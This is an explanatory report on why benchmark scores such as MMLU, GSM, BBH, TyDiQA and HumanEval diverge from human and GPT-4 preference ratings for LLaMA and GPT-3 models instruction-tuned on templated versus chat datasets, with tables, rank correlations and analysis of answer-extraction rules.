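# Divergence between benchmark scores and human preference ratings for instruction-tuned models

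## Two kinds of instruction data and two kinds of score

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on pairs of requests and desired responses, so that it carries out a request instead of just continuing the text. Researchers commonly score the resulting model in two ways. For a benchmark score, a program checks the model's answers to a fixed set of questions against reference answers and reports how many match or how much they overlap. For a preference rating, a person or a second language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups fine-tuned the same models on different instruction datasets, applied both measures, and found that the two sometimes ranked the models differently.

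Suppose, for example, that someone types "Is it safe to eat reheated rice?" and the reference answer is "yes". One model responds "Yes". Another responds, "It is, as long as you cooled the rice soon after cooking and kept it in the fridge for no more than a day. Some bacterial spores survive boiling and multiply in rice left on the counter. Reheat it until it steams all the way through." A program that looks for an exact match with "yes" gives the first response full marks and the second zero, although both are correct. Someone deciding whether to eat leftover rice would probably prefer the second, because it explains when reheated rice is safe.

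If the request had included "answer yes or no", the same person might well prefer the one-word response. If the longer response had wrongly said that rice left out for two days was safe to eat, the program would still give it zero, and a reader who knew nothing about food safety might still prefer it.

### What instruction tuning changes

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet instruction-tuned. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Many experiments in 2023 started from LLaMA 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released that year.

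Base models often treat a request as a passage to continue. O'Connor (2025), in the university lecture slides *Instructions and Alignment*, reproduces a failure from early work with GPT in which the model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. The remedy is to fine-tune the model on many tasks phrased as instructions, which Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) called instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*.

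The training objective is the one from pretraining with a single change. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go*, the paper that introduced the Tülu models, give it as

L = − Σⱼ mⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where tⱼ is the j-th token of the prompt and response taken together, and mⱼ is 1 for a token in the response and 0 for a token in the prompt. Training lowers L by raising the probability of each response token, given everything before it. Prompt tokens influence the prediction but add no term of their own.

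Each response in the training text also ends with a marker that counts as part of the response, so the model learns when to stop as well as what to write. If most responses in the dataset are a few words long, training favours short responses, whatever information about the subject the model may have learned. As O'Connor notes, supervised fine-tuning also has no way to mark some continuations as worse than others, so the model can only imitate the responses in the dataset.

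### Templated data

Before instruction tuning existed, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had built thousands of labelled datasets for tasks such as translation, summarization and sentiment classification. Templated data consist of such datasets rewritten as instructions.

Natural language inference is a convenient case. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and each row of the dataset holds a premise, a hypothesis and a numeric label: 0 for "follows", 1 for "neither", 2 for "contradicts". Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, who trained a model called T0, describe this template for the prompt:

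If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?

A second template turns the labels 0, 1 and 2 into "yes", "maybe" and "no". In one row from O'Connor's slides, the premise, slightly shortened, is that Jimmy Smith played college football at the University of Colorado. The hypothesis is that the university has a college football team, and the label is 0. A program puts the two sentences into the slots, and the model trains on the resulting question with "yes" as the entire desired response. The template produced that response from the label, so nobody wrote it for a reader.

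Most of the effort in these collections went into varying the prompts. For T0, 36 contributors from 24 institutions helped build a pool of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each of 62 datasets. They also ended every classification prompt with a list of the permitted answers, because a model can say "yes" in many ways and scoring requires one of a fixed set.

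*Super-NaturalInstructions* (SuperNI; Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Each task comes with a written definition and examples of right and wrong output instead of a one-line template, but most are still traditional NLP tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents FLAN V2, which merges the most popular earlier collections and adds new templates.

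All this was meant to make a model good at tasks it had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into clusters by type of task, and tested a model on a cluster only if it had trained on nothing from that cluster. Benchmark accuracy was the natural measure of success, since nearly every task came with an answer key.

### Chat data

Chat data pairs open-ended requests with assistant-style replies. The replies come from people in some datasets and from models in others.

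Open Assistant is the main example of instruction data written by people. More than 13,500 volunteers built it through a web application (Köpf, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Volunteers could write an opening prompt, reply to someone else's prompt as the assistant, continue a conversation as the user, label a message for quality, or rank several replies to the same message. The guidelines called for replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and aware of safety. Volunteers also earned points on a leaderboard, with more points for replies that other volunteers ranked highly. Preference judgments were therefore part of building the dataset, well before anyone used them to score a model.

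OpenAI had earlier paid for something similar. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), it hired 40 contractors to write example responses to prompts from its customers and to prompts the contractors wrote themselves. The contractors also sorted a sample of the customers' prompts by use. Free generation of text made up 45.6% of the sample, brainstorming 11.2%, classification 3.5% and answering questions from a supplied text 2.6%. Classification and reading comprehension, which are common in templated data, were thus a small share of these customers' requests, though the customers were using an early test interface and may not represent users in general.

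ShareGPT is a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, so the requests come from people and the replies from a model. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, reported in its blog post *Vicuna* (2023) that it had fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 of these conversations. The group did not release its copy, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues used a public reproduction.

The two kinds of data differ sharply in shape. Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured the average lengths in tokens for the versions that they trained on:

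| Dataset | Kind | Training examples | Average prompt | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | templated | 100,000 | 355.7 | 31.2 |
| SuperNI | templated | 96,913 | 291.1 | 38.7 |
| Open Assistant | chat | 34,795 | 34.8 | 212.5 |
| ShareGPT | chat | 168,864 | 71.0 | 357.8 |

FLAN V2 examples typically have a long passage followed by a short answer, while Open Assistant examples typically have a short question followed by a long answer. ShareGPT responses are more than eleven times as long as those in FLAN V2. But the kind of data does not strictly determine response length. Baize, a dataset of ChatGPT's conversations with itself, has responses of only 52.8 tokens on average, compared with 53.2 for CoT, a set of academic problems with human-written chains of thought (reasoning written out before the final answer).

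### The benchmarks

Some benchmarks are zero-shot, which means that the prompt contains no worked example. Others are few-shot: the prompt opens with a few solved examples, and in some set-ups these include a chain of thought. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used five benchmarks to measure knowledge and skill:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. The researchers treat it as a test of factual knowledge.
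- GSM (Grade School Math) consists of arithmetic word problems with a number as the answer. They ran 200 of its 1,319 test problems to save time.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, a larger benchmark, and serves as a test of general reasoning.
- TyDiQA consists of questions in 11 typologically diverse languages. In the main set-up the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, and the score is F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer.
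- HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems. The model receives the description of a Python function and has to complete the code, which a program then tests. The Tülu paper calls this benchmark Codex-Eval, to keep it apart from evaluation by humans. Its main figure is an estimate of how often at least one of ten attempts works.

Other studies of the same period use Natural Questions, usually as a closed-book test, in which the model has to answer factual questions with no passage to consult.

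All of these tests need a rule for finding the answer in a response. For GSM, the scoring program takes the last number the model wrote.

### Preference ratings and the prompts behind them

The 80 Vicuna prompts come from the LMSYS blog post. LMSYS devised eight categories, including roleplay, estimation problems and coding, and had GPT-4 generate ten questions for each. GPT-4 also graded the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

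AlpacaEval is larger, with 805 prompts that its makers took from five existing test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from a helpfulness test by Anthropic, and the 80 Vicuna prompts. A model judge, GPT-4 in the Tülu experiments, sees the response of the model under test next to that of Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, in random order, and picks the better one. The win rate, as PyPI's *alpaca eval* page for the software defines it, is the fraction of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model:

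win rate = 100 × (prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model) ÷ 805

Davinci-003 scores 50 on this scale. AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* also warns that model judges may favour longer outputs.

A win rate is a relative score that measures how often responses beat those of one particular rival, and a response can win because the rival's was poor. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) argues for absolute ratings on several dimensions partly for this reason. Wang, Ivison and colleagues collected one absolute judgment, acceptability, alongside pairwise preferences. Their 18 raters, all researchers or students, evaluated responses to 332 prompts from the Self-Instruct and Vicuna sets. They first judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it answered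 the request without significant errors or repetition. They then compared two responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale, which ran from "clearly better" for one response to "clearly better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. In the rice example, both responses could be acceptable, but raters would still prefer one.

### Comparing two orders

Rank correlation measures how far two scores put the same models in the same order. Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank and, if there are no ties, computes

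ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Take four imaginary models that a benchmark ranks A, B, C, D and a judge ranks C, D, A, B. Every model has moved two places, so Σ d² is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/60, or −0.6. If the judge had only swapped A and B, ρ would be 0.8. The measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and with so few models a single swap moves it a long way.

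A low or negative value shows that two scores disagree, but not whether one of them is wrong or they measure different things. A benchmark score is wrong as a measure of knowledge if a model gives the correct answer but loses the mark because the answer is part of a sentence. A preference rating is wrong as a measure of helpfulness if the judge picks the longer response whatever it contains. But one model may give more correct answers while another gives better explanations, and then both scores can be accurate and still disagree. Telling these cases apart takes further experiments, such as scoring the same responses under a more lenient rule, comparing responses of equal length, or checking the facts in the responses that judges prefer.

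## How large the divergence was and on which tests it appeared

Between March 2022 and June 2023, four teams each fine-tuned a base model several times, on templated data and on other instruction data, and had people or GPT-4 rate the responses. In all four studies, the models trained on templated data received lower ratings than the best of the other models, usually by a wide margin. On benchmarks, templated data raised scores on some tests, made little difference on others, and sharply lowered scores on programming problems.

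### Ratings by people in 2022

The earliest comparison comes from Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. They trained one copy on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from the data used to train T0. They trained a third, the supervised baseline, on contractors' written responses to about 13,000 prompts. InstructGPT, the model that the paper introduced, had similar supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, in which a second model, trained to predict the contractors' preferences, scored its responses.

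Contractors compared how the models responded to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of 4 points.

InstructGPT, however, had both contractor-written responses and reinforcement learning, which the templated models lacked. Comparing the templated models with the supervised baseline better isolates the effect of the training data, because the baseline was trained on contractor-written responses but also had no reinforcement learning. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against this baseline and the T0 model won 26.8%, each with a margin of error of 2 points. InstructGPT won 73.4%. By this measure, replacing FLAN with contractor-written responses improved the ratings about as much as adding reinforcement learning did.

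Ouyang and colleagues gave the templated models one advantage by keeping the version from each of their training runs that scored highest with the model that predicts preferences. The set-up also favoured the baseline, since the test prompts came from the same source as most of its training prompts and the raters belonged to the team that had written its training responses. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, but this is not direct evidence about FLAN and T0.

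On a quality scale from 1 to 7, the FLAN and T0 models, which were tuned on templated data, scored higher than GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, when GPT-3 was given an ordinary prompt. They scored about the same as GPT-3 when its prompt began with a few well-chosen examples. Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons why FLAN and T0 did not score higher. Classification and question answering, common in public datasets, made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts, and the inputs in such datasets are less varied than real users' requests.

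The same paper reports an early sign of the opposite effect, in which reinforcement learning on the contractors' preferences lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation test. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax". They recovered much of it by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on those three tests.

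*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) reported both benchmark scores and human ratings for one set of fine-tuned GPT-3 models. The researchers had GPT-3 write its own training data. From 175 hand-written tasks, it generated about 52,000 more instructions with inputs and outputs, and a filter removed near-duplicates and obvious failures. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data and, for comparison, on 50,000 examples from T0's data and on 50,000 from SuperNI.

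The benchmark was 119 SuperNI tasks left out of the SuperNI training set, with 100 examples of each. It was scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a response shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8 without fine-tuning, 37.9 after training on T0's data, 39.9 after training on data it had generated itself, and 49.5 after training on SuperNI.

For the ratings, some of the paper's authors wrote 252 new instructions of the kind a user might give, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. They also graded the responses on four levels, from "valid and satisfying" to irrelevant or invalid. The model trained on its own generated data now beat both the SuperNI and T0 models "by a large margin". If responses with minor errors count as valid, it came within 5 percentage points of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on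 human demonstrations.

Only the SuperNI model changed places, leading on the benchmark but trailing in the human ratings. The T0 model trailed on both. Wang, Kordi and colleagues attributed SuperNI's benchmark lead to the similar style and formatting of its training and test instructions. Their ratings also need some caution, because the graders had designed the method that won. The preference is unlikely to come from training on long responses, since the generated outputs averaged only 18.9 words.

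The amount of data that was enough also depended on the measure. As the researchers added generated instructions, the SuperNI score stopped rising after a few hundred, while the ratings kept improving up to about 16,000. Anyone using only the benchmark would have stopped collecting data long before performance on users' requests stopped improving.

### MMLU and chat scores at four model sizes

By 2023 researchers could run these comparisons on LLaMA, and a cheaper method of fine-tuning let them train many more models. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, stored each weight of the base model in 4 bits instead of 16, left those weights fixed, and trained only some small added matrices. If a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, its output becomes

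Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the added matrices, which together have far fewer entries than W, and s is a constant. The compression seems to have cost little accuracy. In one check, LLaMA 13B trained on FLAN V2 scored 50.7 on MMLU with 4-bit weights and 50.6 with 16-bit weights.

The team fine-tuned LLaMA on eight instruction datasets. They measured MMLU accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt, and had GPT-4 grade the responses to the 80 Vicuna prompts. For each prompt GPT-4 saw the model's response beside ChatGPT's and gave both a mark out of ten. The Vicuna score is the model's marks as a percentage of ChatGPT's:

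Vicuna score = 100 × (marks for the tested model) ÷ (marks for ChatGPT)

At 13 billion parameters the results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals for the Vicuna score:

| Training data | Contents | MMLU | Vicuna score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | – | 46.9 | – |
| Open Assistant | volunteers' conversations | 46.4 | 90.4 ± 5.2 |
| Alpaca | responses generated by an OpenAI model | 47.8 | 69.4 ± 4.2 |
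| HH-RLHF | assistant replies that people preferred | 44.6 | 62.5 ± 4.7 |
| Unnatural Instructions | responses generated by an OpenAI model | 48.1 | 60.5 ± 4.2 |
| Chip2 | mixture of instructions, code and dialogue | 41.6 | 59.5 ± 4.7 |
| Longform | existing texts with generated instructions | 43.2 | 53.6 ± 5.2 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3's own generated data | 33.3 | 49.1 ± 4.6 |
| FLAN V2 | templated data | 51.4 | 47.0 ± 3.6 |

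FLAN V2 produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest Vicuna score. Its last place on Vicuna is uncertain because its interval overlaps with Self-Instruct's. Still, GPT-4 gave the two models nearly equal marks even though their MMLU scores were 18 points apart.

Dettmers and colleagues concluded that there was "partial orthogonality" between the benchmarks, meaning that a high score on one did not imply a high score on the other. Most of the disagreement at this size comes from one dataset, FLAN V2. The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated here from the table, is 0.14 for all eight datasets and 0.71 without FLAN V2. With only seven datasets, even a correlation of 0.71 could be due to chance, but the remaining models show no sign of a conflict between MMLU and chat quality.

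The comparison with Open Assistant at all four sizes of LLaMA shows how each side of the divergence changed with scale:

| LLaMA size | MMLU, no tuning | MMLU, FLAN V2 | MMLU, Open Assistant | Vicuna, FLAN V2 | Vicuna, Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35.1 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 87.0 |
| 13B | 46.9 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 90.4 |
| 33B | 57.8 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 38.0 | 97.8 |
| 65B | 63.4 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 48.4 | 99.3 |

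FLAN V2's lead over Open Assistant on MMLU shrinks from 7.9 points at 7B to 1.7 at 65B, while its deficit on the Vicuna score grows from 42 points to 51. At 65B, tuning on FLAN V2 improved on the base model's MMLU score by only half a point, so most of the knowledge that MMLU tests was available before instruction tuning. Tuning on Open Assistant lowered MMLU scores slightly below the base model's at the three larger sizes, but it brought the 65B model almost level with ChatGPT on the Vicuna test, as scored by GPT-4.

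The order of presentation affected the size of the gap. GPT-4 tended to give the first response a higher mark, so the researchers averaged over both orders. FLAN V2 at 13B scored 32.4 when ChatGPT's response came first and 61.2 when its own response came first. Open Assistant scored 87.3 and 93.4 in the same two orders. The gap between the datasets was therefore large in both orders, at 55 points when ChatGPT's response came first and 32 points when it came second.

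Training details could also have contributed. The team cut off FLAN V2 responses at 128 tokens and Open Assistant conversations at 512. But they also applied the 128-token limit to Alpaca, and the Alpaca model scored 22 points above the FLAN V2 model. They chose their training settings by MMLU accuracy on a development set, so no model had settings chosen for chat.

Dettmers and colleagues suggested that each score depends on how closely the training data resemble the test. They considered FLAN V2 similar to MMLU but not to the chat prompts, and Chip2 similar to the chat prompts but not to MMLU. Chip2 fits this explanation less well than FLAN V2 does. The Chip2 model lost 5 points on MMLU, as expected, but its Vicuna score was only in the middle of the range. In this case, training data that resembled the chat prompts were not enough to produce a high chat score, though they may be necessary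 for one.

### Twelve datasets on LLaMA 13B

A comparison based only on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, cannot show how templated data affect arithmetic or programming. Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran a broader comparison in June 2023. They put twelve datasets into one chat format, fully fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each for two passes through the data, and tested every model on the five benchmarks and on AlpacaEval, which gives the win rate.

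| Training data | Source of the responses | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| FLAN V2 | templated data | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| SuperNI | templated data | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| CoT | templated data with written reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
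| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 8.4 |
| Dolly | employees of Databricks | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003, mainly code | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| Open Assistant | volunteers | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
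| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4, on Alpaca's prompts | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other chat systems | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

The divergence was largest for the FLAN V2 and ShareGPT models, whose MMLU scores differed by 1.3 points while their win rates differed by 67.3 percentage points. GPT-4 preferred the FLAN V2 model to Davinci-003 on about 26 of the 805 prompts, and the ShareGPT model on about 568. At 7 billion parameters, the win rates were almost as far apart, at 3.1% and 62.4%.

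GPT-4's preferences fit the usual summary of such results, but the benchmark scores only partly do. According to that summary, templated data produce models that do well on benchmarks but badly with users, while chat data produce models that please users without knowing more. In GPT-4's comparisons, all three templated datasets have win rates of 6.0 or less.

FLAN V2 raised LLaMA's score on all of the five benchmarks except HumanEval, and ShareGPT raised it on all except TyDiQA. On MMLU, ShareGPT added 7.0 points, nearly as much as FLAN V2's 8.3, while Open Assistant added 1.0. The claim that chat data bring no gain in tested knowledge therefore fits Open Assistant much better than ShareGPT. With five worked examples in the prompt, the MMLU gap between FLAN V2 and ShareGPT was somewhat wider, with scores of 51.2 and 47.7.

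ShareGPT scored higher than FLAN V2 on two benchmarks, HumanEval and GSM. On HumanEval it led 34.1 to 16.8, and it also led at 7B, 21.2 to 12.9. Its lead on GSM, 27.0 to 20.0, is less certain because it amounts to 14 of the 200 problems tested, and at 7B the FLAN V2 model was ahead, 13.0 to 9.5.

ShareGPT averages 36.3 across the five benchmarks and FLAN V2 averages 35.1, a difference of about one point. Wang, Ivison and colleagues published averages of 42.0 and 29.8, a difference of about 12 points, because they included the win rate as a sixth score.

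SuperNI has the lowest five-benchmark average of the twelve datasets, 24.3. It came second on MMLU and first on TyDiQA, but it scored only 4.0 on GSM and 4.5 on BBH, far below the base model, so it is a poor example of good benchmark performance. CoT has the highest average, 39.5, mainly because it scored 40.0 on GSM, where no other dataset passed 27. CoT is therefore stronger evidence than FLAN V2 that a model can score well on benchmarks without being preferred, since its model led on both reasoning tests but won only 6.0% of comparisons.

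### Which benchmarks agreed with the win rate

A single pair of datasets could be cherry-picked, so the values below compare the rankings of all twelve. They are Spearman rank correlations calculated for this report from the table above. Alpaca and Baize tie on win rate, so each gets the average of their two ranks.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with win rate |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.85 |
| BBH | 0.27 |
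| GSM | 0.16 |
| MMLU | −0.14 |
| TyDiQA | −0.92 |

With twelve datasets, the correlation between two unrelated rankings will fall between about −0.59 and 0.59 in 95% of cases. Only the correlations for HumanEval and TyDiQA are outside that range, and they have opposite signs. The five-benchmark average has a correlation of 0.18, which obscures both of these strong correlations.

The correlation for MMLU is too weak to show a conflict between preference and tested knowledge. It mostly reflects two datasets, FLAN V2 and SuperNI, which rank highest on MMLU and lowest on win rate. Without them, the correlation over the remaining ten is 0.49, which could still be due to chance but suggests no conflict among models trained on other kinds of data. Dettmers and colleagues' results had the same pattern, with FLAN V2 as the exception.

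GSM and BBH have a mixed correlation with win rate for a different reason. The model trained on ShareGPT scored well on both and had the highest win rate, which raises the correlation, but the models trained on CoT and FLAN V2 also scored well on both and had very low win rates, which lowers it.

Benchmark scores and win rates disagree almost completely on TyDiQA. Only the three templated datasets and Dolly raised LLaMA's score, and the five datasets with the highest win rates lowered it by 9.6 to 19.7 points. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggested that training on most instruction datasets makes the model forget some of what it had learned, because these datasets contain little text in languages other than English. This explanation does not fit Open Assistant, which includes conversations in many languages and still lowered LLaMA's score by 9.8 points. Answer format may also explain the drops,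 because the F1 score falls when a response adds words to the short reference answer.

The HumanEval results contradict the usual summary most directly, since the models that GPT-4 preferred were also better at writing working code. All three templated datasets made LLaMA worse at programming. Training on GPT4-Alpaca, a general chat dataset, produced a higher score (36.6) than training on Code-Alpaca (34.2). These scores allow ten attempts per problem. With a single attempt, training on ShareGPT left the base model's score almost unchanged (16.2% to 16.1%), while training on FLAN V2 lowered it to 9.0%. The correlation between single-attempt scores and win rate is again 0.85.

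The researchers also ran TruthfulQA, a set of 818 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of answers that two language models, trained for this task, judge both truthful and informative. The ShareGPT model scored 60.0 and the FLAN V2 model 33.4. Both gave informative answers 91.2% of the time, so the gap reflects truthfulness (68.5% for ShareGPT and 42.1% for FLAN V2) rather than how often they declined to answer. Across all twelve datasets, TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.80 with win rate. TruthfulQA, also a test of facts, thus favours the chat-trained model far more than MMLU favours the templated one, though its scores depend on a model's judgment rather than an answer key.

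The 7B models give similar results on the benchmarks with a full set of scores. The correlation with win rate is −0.20 for MMLU, 0.24 for GSM and 0.67 for HumanEval. These results do not independently confirm the others, because the training data and the judge were the same. Some of the twelve datasets also overlap. For example, GPT4-Alpaca reuses Alpaca's prompts, and FLAN V2 contains SuperNI tasks. The correlations may not hold for instruction data outside this collection.

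### Who rated the templated models

Most of the largest differences above come from GPT-4's ratings. Human raters in the Tülu study compared a 65B Tülu model with ChatGPT, a 7B Tülu model, and a 65B model trained on a mixture of human-written datasets that included FLAN V2. None of these models was trained on FLAN V2 alone. The human-rated tournament by Dettmers and colleagues included no FLAN V2 model. The human evidence against templated data therefore comes mainly from Ouyang and colleagues, with a smaller set of expert ratings from the Self-Instruct study.

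Human raters and GPT-4 both preferred the competing models to those trained on FLAN, but their win rates are hard to compare. OpenAI's contractors preferred the FLAN model to the supervised baseline in about 30% of comparisons, while GPT-4 preferred LLaMA 13B trained on FLAN V2 to Davinci-003 in 3.2%. The two evaluations used different base models, prompts and opponents, and a win rate depends heavily on the opponent.

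Results for Self-Instruct data differed between the two studies. Experts rated GPT-3 trained on these data far above GPT-3 trained on SuperNI. In the Tülu study, LLaMA 13B had a win rate against Davinci-003 of 5.0% when trained on Self-Instruct and 4.2% when trained on SuperNI, a difference of about six prompts, even though 252 of the 805 prompts came from the expert evaluation. Perhaps LLaMA gained less than GPT-3 from text that GPT-3 had written, or the experts were generous to their own method. Davinci-003 may also have been so much better than both LLaMA models that the win rate could barely separate them. Having people directly compare LLaMA models trained on FLAN V2, Self-Instruct and ShareGPT would help to decide between these explanations, but neither 2023 study did this.

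## What the benchmark scores recorded

Templated data raise MMLU scores, and this gain is well documented. It is the main evidence for the claim that templated data teach a model facts, but inferring this from the gain assumes that MMLU measures only knowledge, which is doubtful.

A multiple-choice question might ask which gas plants absorb from the air, with carbon dioxide as option C of four. One model picks the wrong letter because it learned nothing about photosynthesis in pretraining. Another has learned the fact but writes "Plants take in carbon dioxide" where the scoring program accepts only a letter. A third knows the fact and answers with a letter, but it has seen few lettered questions and tends to choose A whatever the options are. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) mention in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this bias towards A is especially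 strong in smaller models. All three models score zero on the question. Training could therefore raise the score by teaching a model to answer with a letter, or to match letters to options, without teaching it anything about plants.

### MMLU with and without worked examples

Worked examples in a prompt leave the model's weights unchanged and do not contain the answers to the test questions, but they do show what a question and an answer look like. Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran every model on MMLU with no examples and again with five. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B, with the change from the base model:

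| Training data | Zero-shot | Change | Five-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | – | 46.4 | – |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | +8.3 | 51.2 | +4.8 |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | +7.4 | 50.3 | +3.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | +7.0 | 47.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | +4.6 | 47.1 | +0.7 |
| CoT | 44.2 | +1.9 | 45.2 | −1.2 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | +1.0 | 36.7 | −9.7 |

Adding five examples to the prompt raised the base model's score by 4.1 points, so something other than missing facts accounted for part of its low zero-shot score. Models tuned on eleven of the twelve datasets outscored the base model without examples, but only five of the datasets produced a higher score than the base model when both were given examples. Adding examples reduced the gain from ShareGPT by more than four fifths and the gain from FLAN V2 by about two fifths.

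The Open Assistant model scored 6.6 points lower with five solved questions in the prompt than with none. Those examples cannot have removed facts from the model, so the loss must come from how it responds to a prompt in that format. Dettmers and colleagues did not see this loss. Their own Open Assistant model, also built on LLaMA 13B, scored 46.4 with five examples. The two studies' scores for the base model and for FLAN V2 are within half a point of each other, which suggests that the ten-point gap on Open Assistant comes from how each team trained on it. Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation and trained small matrices added to the model. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used a larger version of the dataset and updated every weight.

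Examples explain much less of FLAN V2's gain at 7B. Training on FLAN V2 raised the base model's score by 13.9 points without examples and 13.1 with them, while ShareGPT's gain fell from 13.0 to 5.7. FLAN V2 must have given the smaller model something that five examples could not, which could be facts or long practice with questions that list the allowed answers.

### How the program finds the answer

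For BBH and GSM, the program has to find the answer in the model's output. Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran both benchmarks in two set-ups. The worked examples in the prompt give only the final answer in the direct set-up, and show the reasoning before the answer in the chain-of-thought set-up.

| Model | BBH, direct | BBH, chain of thought | GSM, direct | GSM, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
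| LLaMA 7B | 32.2 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| LLaMA 7B + SuperNI | 37.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 37.1 | 39.3 | 7.0 | 14.5 |
| LLaMA 13B + SuperNI | 9.4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaMA 13B + FLAN V2 | 41.7 | 40.8 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| LLaMA 13B + ShareGPT | 23.1 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4 | 50.9 | 88.0 | 35.0 | 92.5 |

On BBH with direct answers, the model trained on FLAN V2 scored 41.7 and the model trained on ShareGPT scored 23.1. With chain-of-thought prompting the two were level, which suggests that the direct scores did not measure general reasoning.

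Part of the reason is the extraction rule. In the chain-of-thought set-up, the program takes the first word after "So the answer is", or the entire response if that phrase is missing. If the reference answer is "no", a response that ends with "So the answer is no" is marked correct, and so is the single word "no", because the entire response matches. "The two statements conflict, so it must be no" scores zero, although it is correct and gives a reason.

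This rule probably accounts for most of the drop from 37.4 to 3.3 in the 7B model trained on SuperNI. Many BBH tasks have only a few fixed options, so even random guesses in the right form would score well above 3.3. The model also cannot have skipped the reasoning and written bare answers in the expected form, because those would have scored about as well as its direct answers. So most of its responses must have been in a form the program could not match. But the 13B SuperNI model also did badly when it answered directly, so something besides the missing phrase went wrong there.

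The 13B model trained on ShareGPT scored 14 points below the base model on direct BBH and slightly above it with chain of thought. At 7B, the ShareGPT model's direct score was 9.7. Wang, Ivison and colleagues don't say how they extracted direct answers, but a program that accepts only a bare answer would reject one with an explanation, which chat-trained models tend to add. The deficit was absent at 30B, where the ShareGPT model scored 42.2 and the base model 41.4, and smaller at 65B, where they scored 40.0 and 46.2. Larger models may be better at copying the short form of the examples.

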